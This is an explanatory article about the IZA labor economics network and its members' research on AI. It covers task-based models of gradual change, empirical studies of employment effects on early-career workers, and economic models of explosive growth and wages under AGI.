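# The IZA Network and Transformative AI: Labor Economists on Gradual Change, Explosive Growth and the End of Work

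## The IZA network and the terms of the debate

IZA, the Institute of Labor Economics, was a private research institute in Bonn, Germany, that operated from 1998 to the end of 2025. Its German name, Forschungsinstitut zur Zukunft der Arbeit, means "research institute for the future of work". The Bonn staff was small, about 30 people after a 2016 restructuring, and most of the work published under IZA's name came from an outside network of more than 2,000 economists who study wages, employment, education, migration and related subjects. Since January 2026, the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER), a public research institute, has coordinated that network under the name IZA@LISER.

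Members of the IZA network have written a good deal about artificial intelligence, mostly from the gradualist side of a wider argument about how much AI will change the economy. Gradualists expect AI to change work over decades, mainly by shifting tasks between people and machines. They expect some workers to lose and others to gain, but think employers will still need human labor. The opposing view is that AI able to do nearly everything people do for pay would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Output could then grow many times faster than it does today, and human labor could lose most of its economic importance.

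### What the terms mean

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to do all, or nearly all, economically valuable work that people do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) puts the definition of AGI in a form that fits an economic model. With AGI, it becomes feasible to perform all economically valuable work using compute, meaning computing power. A machine that could do a job but costs ten times a worker's wage would satisfy this definition and leave the worker employed, so AGI could exist for some time before the economy looked very different. Conversely, AI that could do only part of human work might still transform the economy if that part included, say, most scientific research.

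Explosive growth means that world output grows about ten times faster than it does today, and writers often set the threshold at 30 percent a year. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30 percent, it would double in a little over two and a half years and reach almost fourteen times its starting size after a decade.

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay. It can move in the opposite direction from wages. If the labor share falls from 60 percent to 30 percent while national income triples, total pay rises by half. Restrepo concludes that in an AGI economy with ever more compute, the labor share converges to zero, while wages settle at the value of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work. Anton Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, likewise expects progress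 toward AGI to diminish the role of labor and bring unprecedented productivity gains, and lists income distribution among the resulting worries.

AI exposure is the term that causes the most misunderstanding in news coverage. It measures how far the tasks of an occupation overlap with what AI can do, not how many jobs will be lost. A tool that covers part of a job may replace the worker or make the worker more productive, and the exposure score is the same either way. In a paper in IZA's own series, Stefania Albanesi and colleagues compared exposure scores built by other researchers with employment data for sixteen European countries. According to ITIF's *AI-Enabled Automation Positively Associated With Changes in Occupation Employment Shares* (2023), a commentary from a technology policy think tank in Washington, the more exposed occupations tended to gain employment share. This is only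 a correlation, but it is enough to show that a high exposure score does not by itself predict decline. The paper dates from June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so it provides very little evidence about the systems now in use.

### Fellows and discussion papers

The Deutsche Post Foundation, a charity funded by the German postal and logistics company now called DHL Group, set up IZA in 1998. According to IZA's own history, the aim was to create a center for labor economics research and policy advice, free of political and commercial influence. IZA advised the World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission, among others.

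IZA's Research Fellows are established economists, and its Research Affiliates are doctoral students or junior researchers. Nearly all of them work elsewhere, at more than 450 institutions worldwide, and on a conference program the words "and IZA" after a university's name usually mark a member. IZA warned applicants that appointments were "not honorary titles". Members took part in projects, publications and events, and in return IZA gave them an audience for their research and secure remote access to data. New members need a nomination from two current fellows and must then pass an evaluation coordinated by a panel of network members. Under older rules, initial appointments ran for five years, and a committee considered a candidate's publications, their relevance to IZA's research and the person's willingness to collaborate.

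None of these criteria concerns a candidate's opinions. The guidelines for the discussion paper series, where most readers meet the network's work, likewise don't restrict what a paper may conclude. A discussion paper is a study that its authors circulate before a journal has refereed and published it. Only members may submit, the subject must be labor economics or a closely related field, and the paper must not have already appeared in a journal or book. The series had reached 18,507 papers by the count on the IZA@LISER Network's *Discussion Papers* page, and papers in it can contradict each other without the network having to resolve the disagreement. An "IZA study" of AI therefore presents its authors' conclusions, and IZA as an institute took no position on the subject.

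Two of the rules do shape what the series contains, though. The restriction to labor economics probably matters most. Labor economists work mainly with surveys, payroll records and job advertisements, which show what has already happened, whereas most arguments for explosive growth come from growth theory and from forecasts of what AI will be able to do. A network of labor economists would lean toward gradual change even if nobody intended it to. The other rule, in the IZA@LISER Network's guidelines for its *IZA Discussion Paper Series*, is that papers are permanent records that the network does not update, replace or delete. A 2023 paper on what AI can do therefore remains in the series unchanged, even if its authors have since revised it for a journal.

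### The end of the Bonn institute

IZA depended heavily on one foundation for funding, and its trouble began with that foundation. In November 2023, IZA announced that the foundation was reorganizing its institutes and changing how it funded them (IZA 2023). briq, a sister institute for behavioral economics, would merge into IZA, the Berlin office would close, and IZA's chief executive, Simon Jäger, would leave at the end of the year.

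The final decision came on February 24, 2025. In the Deutsche Post Foundation's *Strategic Realignment of the Deutsche Post Stiftung* (2025), the trustees explained that DHL Group's funding had ended. The foundation would take a new name, focus on climate and sustainability, and give grants to outside projects instead of running its own institutes. IZA would stop work on December 31, 2025. The network's advisory panel had no part in the decision, but the foundation now wanted its help finding the network a new home.

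In *IZA in Bonn is closing down by December 31, 2025! Some remarks*, IZA's founding director, Klaus F. Zimmermann (2025), blamed the foundation for a decade of bad decisions about direction, personnel and content. Zimmermann was a party to the dispute, having left in 2016 over an earlier restructuring. The foundation gave a financial explanation, which is compatible with his. In an email to members that Zimmermann reprinted, it said that a full research institute, with a strong in-house team and a busy calendar of events, was "not financially viable" on the money available.

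Finding a solution for the network took six months. On August 20, 2025, IZA and LISER told members that LISER would take over the network on January 1, 2026 (IZA 2025). LISER dates from 1989 and has a staff of about 200. It received the discussion papers, the summer school, the main thematic workshops, a visiting program for fellows, and IZA World of Labor, a website of short articles that summarize research for policymakers and teachers. LISER (2026) has confirmed that a series of online workshops with the OECD also continues.

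The institute itself did not move. The research team in Bonn is gone, and the company that employed it is in liquidation. IZA's other publication series ended before 2026, but their contents remain available on the authors' profile pages, according to the IZA@LISER Network's *Publications* page. IZA lists no winner of its main prize after 2018, and plans for future awards are still in development. The practical loss for research on AI is modest, since outside members wrote most of the papers. The larger loss is a center in Germany that could hire its own researchers and pursue a question for years on private money.

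### AI at the network's meetings

Conference programs roughly show what researchers in a field consider worth discussing. At IZA conferences, AI came up mostly as a tool people use at work or in hiring.

IZA's annual summer school brings doctoral students together with senior economists, and in 2023 it met near Berlin from June 29 to July 4. Two of the student talks were about generative AI, which produces text or images. Whitney Zhang and Shakked Noy of MIT were scheduled to present "Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence", and Noy gave another talk on "Equilibrium Effects of Generative AI". An experiment on productivity measures what a tool does for the people who use it, while equilibrium effects are those that remain after firms, wages and prices have adjusted. The senior faculty lectured that year on immigration, unions, unemployment insurance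 and inequality between firms.

IZA celebrated its 25th anniversary in Berlin the day after the summer school ended, with a panel that included Germany's labor minister, Hubertus Heil, and the Harvard economist Jason Furman. In its summary, IZA (2023) treats AI as a question of occupational profiles and the demand for skills, and also covers past labor market reforms and population aging. By 2024, the summer school program no longer had any lecture or poster with AI in its title.

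Job matching received more sustained attention. IZA's data center co-organized a yearly workshop on how workers and vacancies find each other online, which met at LISER in September 2024. IZA (2024) lists a session on algorithms and AI in matching, with papers on who is put off by automated screening and on fairness between men and women in job recommendations. Thomas Le Barbanchon gave a keynote on whether AI can improve job search, using 59 million personalized recommendations. The next workshop was in Zurich on September 4 and 5, 2025, four months before the institute closed, and IZA (2025) lists a five-minute slot on the first morning for "Some Words on the Future of IZA". Benjamin Manning, Gili Rusak and John Horton presented "AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs", about software that acts on a person's behalf. John Körtner and Patrick Arni reported a field experiment on how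 caseworkers respond to algorithms. In November the OECD (2025) and IZA held an online workshop on digital tools for the job seekers who struggle most to find work, such as the long-term unemployed.

IZA showed its interest in AI most clearly in February 2025, when it awarded 5,000 euros to the best discussion paper of 2024 on an AI-related topic (IZA, 2025). The winner was *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation*, by Christina Gathmann, Felix Grimm and Erwin Winkler. Gathmann now coordinates the network at LISER. The three economists used patents to measure exposure to AI and to robots, then compared those measures with surveys of what people do at work and administrative records of their careers. Robots mainly reduced routine tasks. AI reduced abstract tasks such as gathering information and raised the demand for monitoring processes. Most of these changes happened within occupations.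 Few workers were displaced, and many moved to less exposed industries. Low-skilled workers tended to lose pay, while high-skilled workers who stayed generally gained. The jury called the paper "the best of modern labor economics". It is a good example of the task-based approach, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks that people or machines can do.

The network did publish on AI in other ways. Between September 2024 and March 2025, IZA's *Posts tagged with 'AI'* covered grading, peer review, readers' attitudes to machine-written stories, and a study by Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström on how to tax labor and capital as automation advances. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (2025), by Nikos Askitas of IZA, explains to labor economists what is new about large language models.

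But none of the four full programs examined here, for the 2023 and 2024 summer schools and the 2024 and 2025 workshops on job matching, lists a talk or poster with AGI, transformative AI or explosive growth in its title. The announcements since the move to Luxembourg do not mention these topics either. The LISER (2026) summer school advertised lectures by Alan Manning and Kristiina Huttunen without naming AI as a theme, and the May 2026 OECD workshop was about working hours. This evidence is limited, because a speaker may raise AGI in a talk about something else and these were only some of the network's meetings. The summer schools are better evidence than the workshops because they cover a broad range of topics, while a workshop on job matching is unlikely to include a theory of world growth.

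The first IZA@LISER conference will be held in Luxembourg on December 10 and 11, 2026, with keynotes by Patricia Cortés of Boston University and Benjamin Schoefer of Berkeley, and Daniel Hamermesh as special guest. According to the IZA@LISER Network's *Inaugural IZA@LISER Conference in Labour Economics to be held in Luxembourg* (2026), the organizers invited papers on labor economics, education, family and gender economics, inequality, innovation, migration and the politics of labor market institutions. AI is not on the list, although a paper on it could easily fit under innovation or inequality. Economists who write about AGI have meanwhile found other outlets. Restrepo's chapter, for instance, is due to appear in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which Korinek is editing with Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson.

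## The task-based case for gradual change

Many economists who expect gradual change reason from a model that Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo developed before ChatGPT existed. Their paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, came out in April 2019 as IZA Discussion Paper 12293 and applies the task-based approach to the whole economy. In a supermarket, for example, a self-checkout takes over the task of scanning goods, while people still stock the shelves and deal with complaints.

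Automation lowers the demand for labor by taking tasks away from workers, which is the displacement effect. It also makes goods cheaper to produce, so customers buy more, and firms need more labor for the tasks that machines can't do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Demand for labor also rises when new tasks emerge in which people have the advantage, as when computers created work for programmers. This is the reinstatement effect. Whether workers as a group gain depends on the sizes of these effects, which need not balance in the model.

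### A ten-task economy

Suppose an economy's output is worth 100 and comes from ten tasks, each accounting for a tenth of the value. Workers do all ten and earn 100. When machines take over two of the tasks, labor's share of income falls from 100 to 80 percent, and if output stays the same, total pay falls to 80. Output must rise by a quarter, to 125, to bring total pay back to 100. If automation raises output by only 10 percent, total pay is 88, which is 12 percent less than before even though the economy has grown.

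Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about what they call "so-so" technologies, machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. These displace as many people as better machines would but add little to output.

If a new task appears that only people can do, and it has the same weight as the others, workers have nine of eleven tasks, or about 82 percent, and output needs to rise by 22 percent instead of 25. If the new task also makes one of the automated tasks obsolete, workers have nine of ten tasks, and output needs to rise by only 11 percent.

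Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated these effects for the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labor by about half a percent a year, and reinstatement raised it by about as much. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement lowered demand by about 0.7 percent a year, and reinstatement raised it by only half that. The postwar decades are good evidence for the gradualist view that new work makes up for lost work, but the later period shows that new work can fall short for thirty years, even without generative AI.

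### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu used the same framework to forecast how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. His calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result under which, for small changes, the economy's productivity gain equals the share of production that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving there.

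Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labor and capital, by 0.66 percent over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percent a year. Drawing on earlier research, he assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within a decade, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested an average saving of 27 percent on labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on them is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives the 0.66 percent gain. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.53 percent, on the grounds that the experiments had covered easy tasks.

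The inputs are out of date. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the language models now in most offices. The 27 percent is an average from experiments with early AI assistants for writing and customer support, while AI agents in late 2026 can also carry out long software jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time in 2025, and surveys in which close to half of American workers used AI. Neither figure directly measures profitable automation, but 4.6 percent of tasks now looks much too low for a ten-year horizon.

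If AI profitably took on half of all tasks and halved their labor costs, the same formula would give a gain of about 13 percent over ten years, or 1.3 percent a year. This is twenty times Acemoglu's figure, but it would only raise world growth from about 3 percent a year to a little over 4, which is not explosive growth.

However, the formula could hardly produce explosive growth with any inputs. It is an approximation for small changes, and it counts only the savings from making existing goods more cheaply. Acemoglu left out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific research because he judged such breakthroughs unlikely to matter much within ten years. The estimate therefore excludes the main mechanism that the other side of the debate relies on, and is best read as a forecast about the chatbots of 2023.

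### Winners and losers in the same job

The ten-task example treats workers as interchangeable. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (IZA Discussion Paper 18565), drop that assumption. In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks with different weights, and workers divide their time in proportion to those weights. When AI takes over one task, workers spend the freed time on the remaining tasks, which then matter more for their pay.

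In one example, a job gives five tasks the weights 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and AI automates the first. The remaining weights each rise by a quarter, to 0, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375, so that they again add up to one. The effect on a worker's pay has two parts. One is the same for everyone in the occupation and depends on how productive the machines are and how the price of the occupation's output changes. The other differs between workers and, in logarithms, equals the automated task's old weight times the gap between the worker's average skill at the remaining tasks and their skill at the automated one.

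Two junior lawyers can be equally good with clients but differ in how fast they review documents, a task with a weight of 0.2. If the fast reviewer's skill at this task is 0.5 above their skill at everything else, and the slow reviewer's is 0.5 below, the fast one earns about 10 percent more than a lawyer with even skills and the slow one about 10 percent less. Once AI reviews the documents, both earn the same. The fast reviewer loses about 10 percent and the slow one gains about as much, although they have the same job title and exposure score.

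Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 descriptions of work tasks into 38 clusters, then used careers and wages from a long-running American survey to estimate how skills vary across people. They assumed that language models automate each cluster in proportion to its exposure score. In this scenario, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average because they can concentrate on what they do best, while workers in highly exposed occupations lose on average. The biggest gains and losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable. High earners tend to have more analytical skill, so low earners gain slightly more.

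These are projections of what would follow if AI automated certain tasks, not measurements. They also depend on enough human tasks remaining to absorb the freed time. As AI takes over more of a job, the remaining weights apply to fewer tasks, and at full automation no human tasks remain to reweight.

### What happened to employment

*AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation* (2024), which won IZA's award, covers AI from before ChatGPT. Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler found around 7,000 AI patents among some 7 million European patent documents. They also used surveys of German workers from 2006, 2012 and 2018, and workers' career records from 2004 to 2021.

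The effects are small. Gathmann and colleagues measure them per standard deviation of AI exposure, roughly the gap between an average industry and a clearly more exposed one. That much extra exposure made workers about 3 percentage points less likely to gather and document information. It cut their time in employment over five years by about 0.5 percent and their earnings by 1.2 percent, and raised their chance of changing employer by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 36 percent. Workers without a degree lost 2.5 percent of earnings. Graduates who stayed with their employer gained about 1.5 percent and did more teaching and training. This fits the task model well, since AI displaced some tasks for everyone and created new work mainly for those with other skills. The task shifts more than doubled between the first survey and the last, so even this older AI had a growing effect.

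A Swedish program allows a cleaner test of cause and effect because it subsidized AI adoption in some small and mid-sized firms but not others. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (Discussion Paper 18267), Hellsten, Khanna and colleagues (2025) compared firms that won the subsidy with unsuccessful applicants or other non-recipients, weighted so that the group's earlier record resembled that of the winners. The subsidized firms advertised more jobs for five years, mostly in AI and white-collar work, but the economists detected no change in employment. They suggest that firms struggled to fill the posts or needed other investments first. However, small firms that take a subsidy to adopt AI may not behave like large ones that adopt it to cut costs.

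Discussion Paper 18521, by Alexander Bick and four colleagues, looks at whole industries. According to the abstract in IZA@LISER's *New IZA DPs* (2026), a mailing of new papers, surveys of workers and firms from 2025 and 2026 show large gaps in AI adoption between the United States and Europe and within Europe. Differences in workforces and types of firm explain an important share of the gaps, and adoption is higher where managers encourage it. Industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, to a similar degree in the United States and Europe, but no clear difference in employment. The correlation doesn't establish that AI caused the growth, but it is some evidence against the view that AI barely affects productivity.

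Denmark has the most direct data on individual users. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked their answers to administrative records up to December 2024. Chatbot users' pay and hours did not change relative to those of comparable non-users, and the data rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2 percent. Yet nearly one in five users saved more than an hour on days when they used a chatbot, and where employers supported AI, one in five had taken on new tasks, which is an early stage of the reinstatement effect.

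### Norway's monthly records

Norway should be a good place to find early effects. About 35 percent of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, against an EU average of 15 percent, according to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl 2026, Discussion Paper 18767) uses records up to February 2026 for all private-sector employees aged 21 to 60. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

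Employment grew by 0.1 percent in the most exposed group and 0.3 percent in the least exposed. These are total changes since October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. The gap of 0.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 2 points, so the data are compatible with a relative loss or gain of around 4 percent. They rule out a collapse of exposed occupations but not a modest decline.

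The results for young people depend on how one defines young. Among workers aged 21 to 30, the most exposed group did not fall behind, although the number of software developers of that age fell by about 18 percent relative to population. Hernæs and Kostøl repeated the analysis for full-time workers aged 22 to 25 in larger firms. Employment in the most and least exposed groups moved together until spring 2025. By February 2026, a gap of about 35 log points had opened, so employment in the most exposed group was roughly 30 percent lower than if it had kept pace. Hernæs and Kostøl treat this as an emerging pattern, not an established effect, because the estimate is very imprecise and the groups had already moved differently before ChatGPT.

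The data in the other Nordic studies end before this gap appears. The Danish records stop in December 2024, and another Norwegian study, which found no special harm to young workers, used data only to March 2025.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through June 2026, using records from the payroll company ADP. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace. The shortfall was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent.

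Employers reduced the number of beginners they employ mainly by hiring fewer, not by dismissing them. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the payroll data. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in digital services could also have hurt the exposed occupations. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, so it is hard to attribute the whole decline to a downturn in the technology industry.

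Job advertisements provide similar evidence. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Discussion Paper 18723), examined nearly all online vacancies in the United States. After ChatGPT's release, openings for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. They found no such decline in mechanical engineering, their comparison field. Employers also began asking for more experience for the same job titles. Evidence of harm to beginners therefore comes from both inside and outside the IZA network.

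In Germany, the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, has started an early indicator of AI's effects. Its working paper *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports falling employment among people starting their careers in highly exposed occupations, but stable employment overall. Clemens Fuest, ifo's president, sees "no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI".

The junior share of a company's staff can fall without the number of junior workers falling. For *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026), Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink studied 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job postings from 41 countries. They compared foreign subsidiaries of companies that adopted generative AI with similar subsidiaries of other companies. The junior share fell in the adopters' subsidiaries, mainly because they employed more senior people. Humlum and Vestergaard also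 found that Denmark's decline in early-career jobs did not come from the firms that adopted chatbots.

Together, these studies make it likely that AI has already reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, most clearly in software, but the size of the effect is uncertain. They show no sign of a general fall in employment. Both findings are compatible with gradual change, which can still harm someone who graduated in 2025.

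### Past data and stronger AI

These records describe past systems at past levels of use, and both have been changing quickly. The exposure scores in the Norwegian study are based on judgments from early 2023 about what language models could do. In one series of Norwegian surveys that Hernæs and Kostøl cite, 24 percent of firms used AI in 2023, and two years later 55 percent did. A gradualist can fairly reply that capable AI has been on sale for years and that firms still needed time to reorganize around it. Slow adoption in the past is evidence about future adoption, but it is weaker evidence if later systems can do whole jobs and so need less reorganization.

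Common measures of exposure to AI also differ widely in how well they predict which workers actually use it, according to a Danish study by Giuseppe Pulito and colleagues that IZA@LISER listed in the same mailing. Measures built from patents or focused on language models did worse than those built from AI benchmarks. If a measure misclassifies many workers, the difference between the exposed and less exposed groups will usually look smaller than it is. Comparing the groups also misses anything that affects both, such as a general fall in wages.

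Even perfect data on the early stages of automation might not show where it ends. In the ten-task economy, employment records from the stage when machines do two tasks would look the same whether automation later stopped at three or went on to ten. To protect total pay, output has to rise by 25 percent when machines do two tasks, double when they do five, and grow tenfold when they do nine. When they do all ten, the case Restrepo's later model of AGI addresses, no rise is enough.

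The gradualist case therefore depends on new human tasks continuing to appear. In the Danish survey, about 35 percent of the new tasks that chatbots created involved reviewing AI output or checking that it complied with rules. People will keep that work only as long as they do it better or more cheaply than another AI system.

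## The case for explosive growth and the end of human labor

Economists who take explosive growth seriously mostly start with AI's possible effect on research, which Acemoglu's 2024 estimate left out. A machine can serve only one factory at a time, but every factory can use the same new idea. If AI could produce ideas, and those ideas led to better AI, growth could speed up without anyone hiring more scientists. A separate argument about wages starts from the cost of computing power and could hold even if growth never exploded.

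### Research that speeds up research

Growth theorists usually describe the production of ideas with an equation like this one:

dA/dt = δR^λA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if earlier knowledge makes research easier, and negative if research gets harder because the easy ideas have already been found.

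When researchers are human and φ is below 1, the number of researchers limits growth. If that number rises by n percent a year, technology eventually grows by λn/(1 − φ) percent a year. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 for the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira 2024, IZA Discussion Paper 16766). With that estimate and λ at 1, technology eventually grows by only about 0.3 percent a year if the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year.

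Now suppose AI does the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The flow of ideas is then proportional to A^(φ+λ). Growth slows over time if φ + λ is below 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and speeds up with every advance if it is above 1. If φ + λ is 1.5 and technology starts growing by 3 percent a year, the rate reaches 6 percent once technology has quadrupled, and after about 67 years the equation gives an infinite level of technology. Economists call this a singularity. No real economy could reach it, so the result is best read as very fast growth until something outside the model stops it.

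On Bloom's estimate, though, φ + λ is about −1.1, so automated research would not cause an explosion by itself. The case needs a second feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more machines and more research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI can substitute for workers in general, so output depends only on technology and capital, and investment can increase both. On Bloom's estimate, doubling research spending eventually raises technology by about 25 percent. If doubling the machines also doubles output at a given level of technology, then doubling both research spending and machines eventually raises output about two and a half times, which leaves more to invest in the next round. This loop doesn't work today because production also needs human workers, and firms can't increase the population by investing their profits.

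Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a route to explosive growth that needs no new ideas. They estimated that enough hardware to match one human brain cost about $15,000. Under the strong assumptions that AI software is as efficient as the brain and as productive as the average American worker, an economy that invested about 20 percent of its output could add digital workers fast enough to grow by 30 percent a year. They reviewed nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

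In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the two loops in a model with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would run more AI researchers. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. This estimate assumes that software research is fully automated, so it is not a forecast of when an explosion would begin. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

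Restrepo also lets AI do science, but his model produces no singularity because he takes the growth of computing power as given, which removes the loop in which output buys more computers. Growth can still be explosive. In his model, output grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of computing power, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3.1, which corresponds to Bloom's estimate, and computing power grows by 30 percent a year, output would grow by about 40 percent a year.

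### Wages at the price of computing power

Restrepo, who co-wrote the task model that much of the network's research builds on, uses tasks in his AGI chapter too. The task-based approach therefore does not imply gradual change by itself. The conclusions change because he assumes that computers can eventually do every task for some finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. (He discloses that he has sat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company, since May 2025.)

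In this economy, a worker is worth the computing power that the worker saves. Suppose replacing an accountant takes computing power that could otherwise produce $40,000 worth of goods a year. An employer would pay the accountant up to $40,000 a year, because above that the computer is cheaper. The accountant's work still has value, but the wage no longer rises with the economy.

The simplest version is output = C + L, where C is computing power and L is labor, each equal to 1 at the start. An extra unit of labor always adds one unit of output, so the wage stays at 1. If C grows by 30 percent a year while L stays constant, C reaches about 13.8 after ten years and output rises from 2 to 14.8. Workers still earn 1 in total, but their share of output falls from 50 to about 7 percent.

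How soon this could happen depends on available computing power. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10^21 operations per second, and cites figures for the human brain as low as 10^15. Even at that low figure, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. Computers would need 34 years to catch up if their capacity grew 30 percent a year, or 13 years if it doubled every year. In the model, the labor share would fall to half only at that point. These estimates are very rough because nobody knows how much computing a given job takes.

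Restrepo is less gloomy about the level of pay. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, because workers could always produce things the old way among themselves and earn what they used to earn. Some individuals could still lose a great deal. The argument fails if workers need land or energy and must outbid the AI economy for them, though Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both.

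If scarce computing power is the constraint, firms automate gradually and total wages rise as they do. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for the right algorithm, pay can drop suddenly when AI masters the last task in which an occupation's skills were scarce.

### When some tasks still need people

A different formula reverses the result. Suppose output is 2/(1/X + 1/L), where X is machine input and L is labor. Both inputs again start at 1, and so does output. The economy now needs both inputs, and each limits what the other can do. Because 1/L stays at 1, output can never exceed 2, however large X becomes. As machines become abundant, labor's share, X/(X + L), rises toward one, and the wage rises from 0.5 toward 2.

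The table applies ten years of 30 percent annual growth in machine input to both economies.

| After ten years | Machines can replace labor: C + L | Labor is a bottleneck: 2/(1/X + 1/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Output, relative to the start | 7.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Wage, relative to the start | unchanged | 3.5 times |
| Labor share | 7 percent | 93 percent |

Machines are equally abundant in both columns. The columns differ in whether some task that the economy can't do without still needs people, which is the main point of disagreement. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0.5 in the second formula, the same value that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use for substitution between tasks in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Above one, an abundant input can make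 up for a scarce one. But an elasticity between tasks doesn't determine who performs each task. If a computer can also do the scarce task, labor stops being a bottleneck.

High wages would also encourage firms to automate the scarce task. Restrepo argues that wages for bottleneck work would rise only until computing power became the cheaper option. He applies this even to work that seems to need a person. He argues that computers can control machines for physical work, and that with enough computing power, an AI therapist who is always available and knows the patient perfectly would make up for the missing human touch. For care and therapy, this is an assumption about what people will want, and economists have little evidence on it.

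People may keep doing some work because growth does not depend on it. Restrepo calls this supplementary work and suggests live performance and hospitality as examples. It would keep people employed, but the cost of automating it would still cap their pay.

Something other than human labor could also be the bottleneck. If electricity ran short, growth would slow, but the gains from scarcity would go to the owners of power plants rather than workers. The labor share could therefore collapse even without explosive growth.

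### Replies from the IZA network

Wim Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University, has raised these questions in the network's series more persistently than most. In a 2019 paper (12218), he argued that neither mass job losses nor a singularity was imminent, partly because AI was expensive for small firms to adopt and deep learning was unlikely to lead to superintelligence. The point about adoption now looks weak, given how quickly firms have taken up chatbots. In a 2022 paper (15713), he wrote that economists had neglected the existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and urged them to study the subject.

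In 2022, Thomas Gries and Naudé published a model (15077) that combines the abilities of AI with human skills. A model in which AI complements people gives them a lasting role largely by assumption. In an earlier paper, the two economists make a point about demand that depends less on that assumption. As Almeida and colleagues summarize it, automation can raise inequality so much that too few people can afford the extra output, and growth stagnates. This could happen if the owners of AI saved their income and nobody borrowed it. But if they spent it on data centers, as the investment loop requires, that spending would supply the demand.

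Almeida and colleagues address explosive growth most directly. In one of their models, AI makes additional researchers more productive, and growth explodes only if the number of researchers keeps rising. In another, AI knowledge and ordinary knowledge each speed up the discovery of the other. That model has a stable growth rate when the difficulty of finding new ideas of both kinds outweighs this effect. Their simulations, based on American data, produce an explosion only under "very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values", and they conclude that explosive growth is not imminent.

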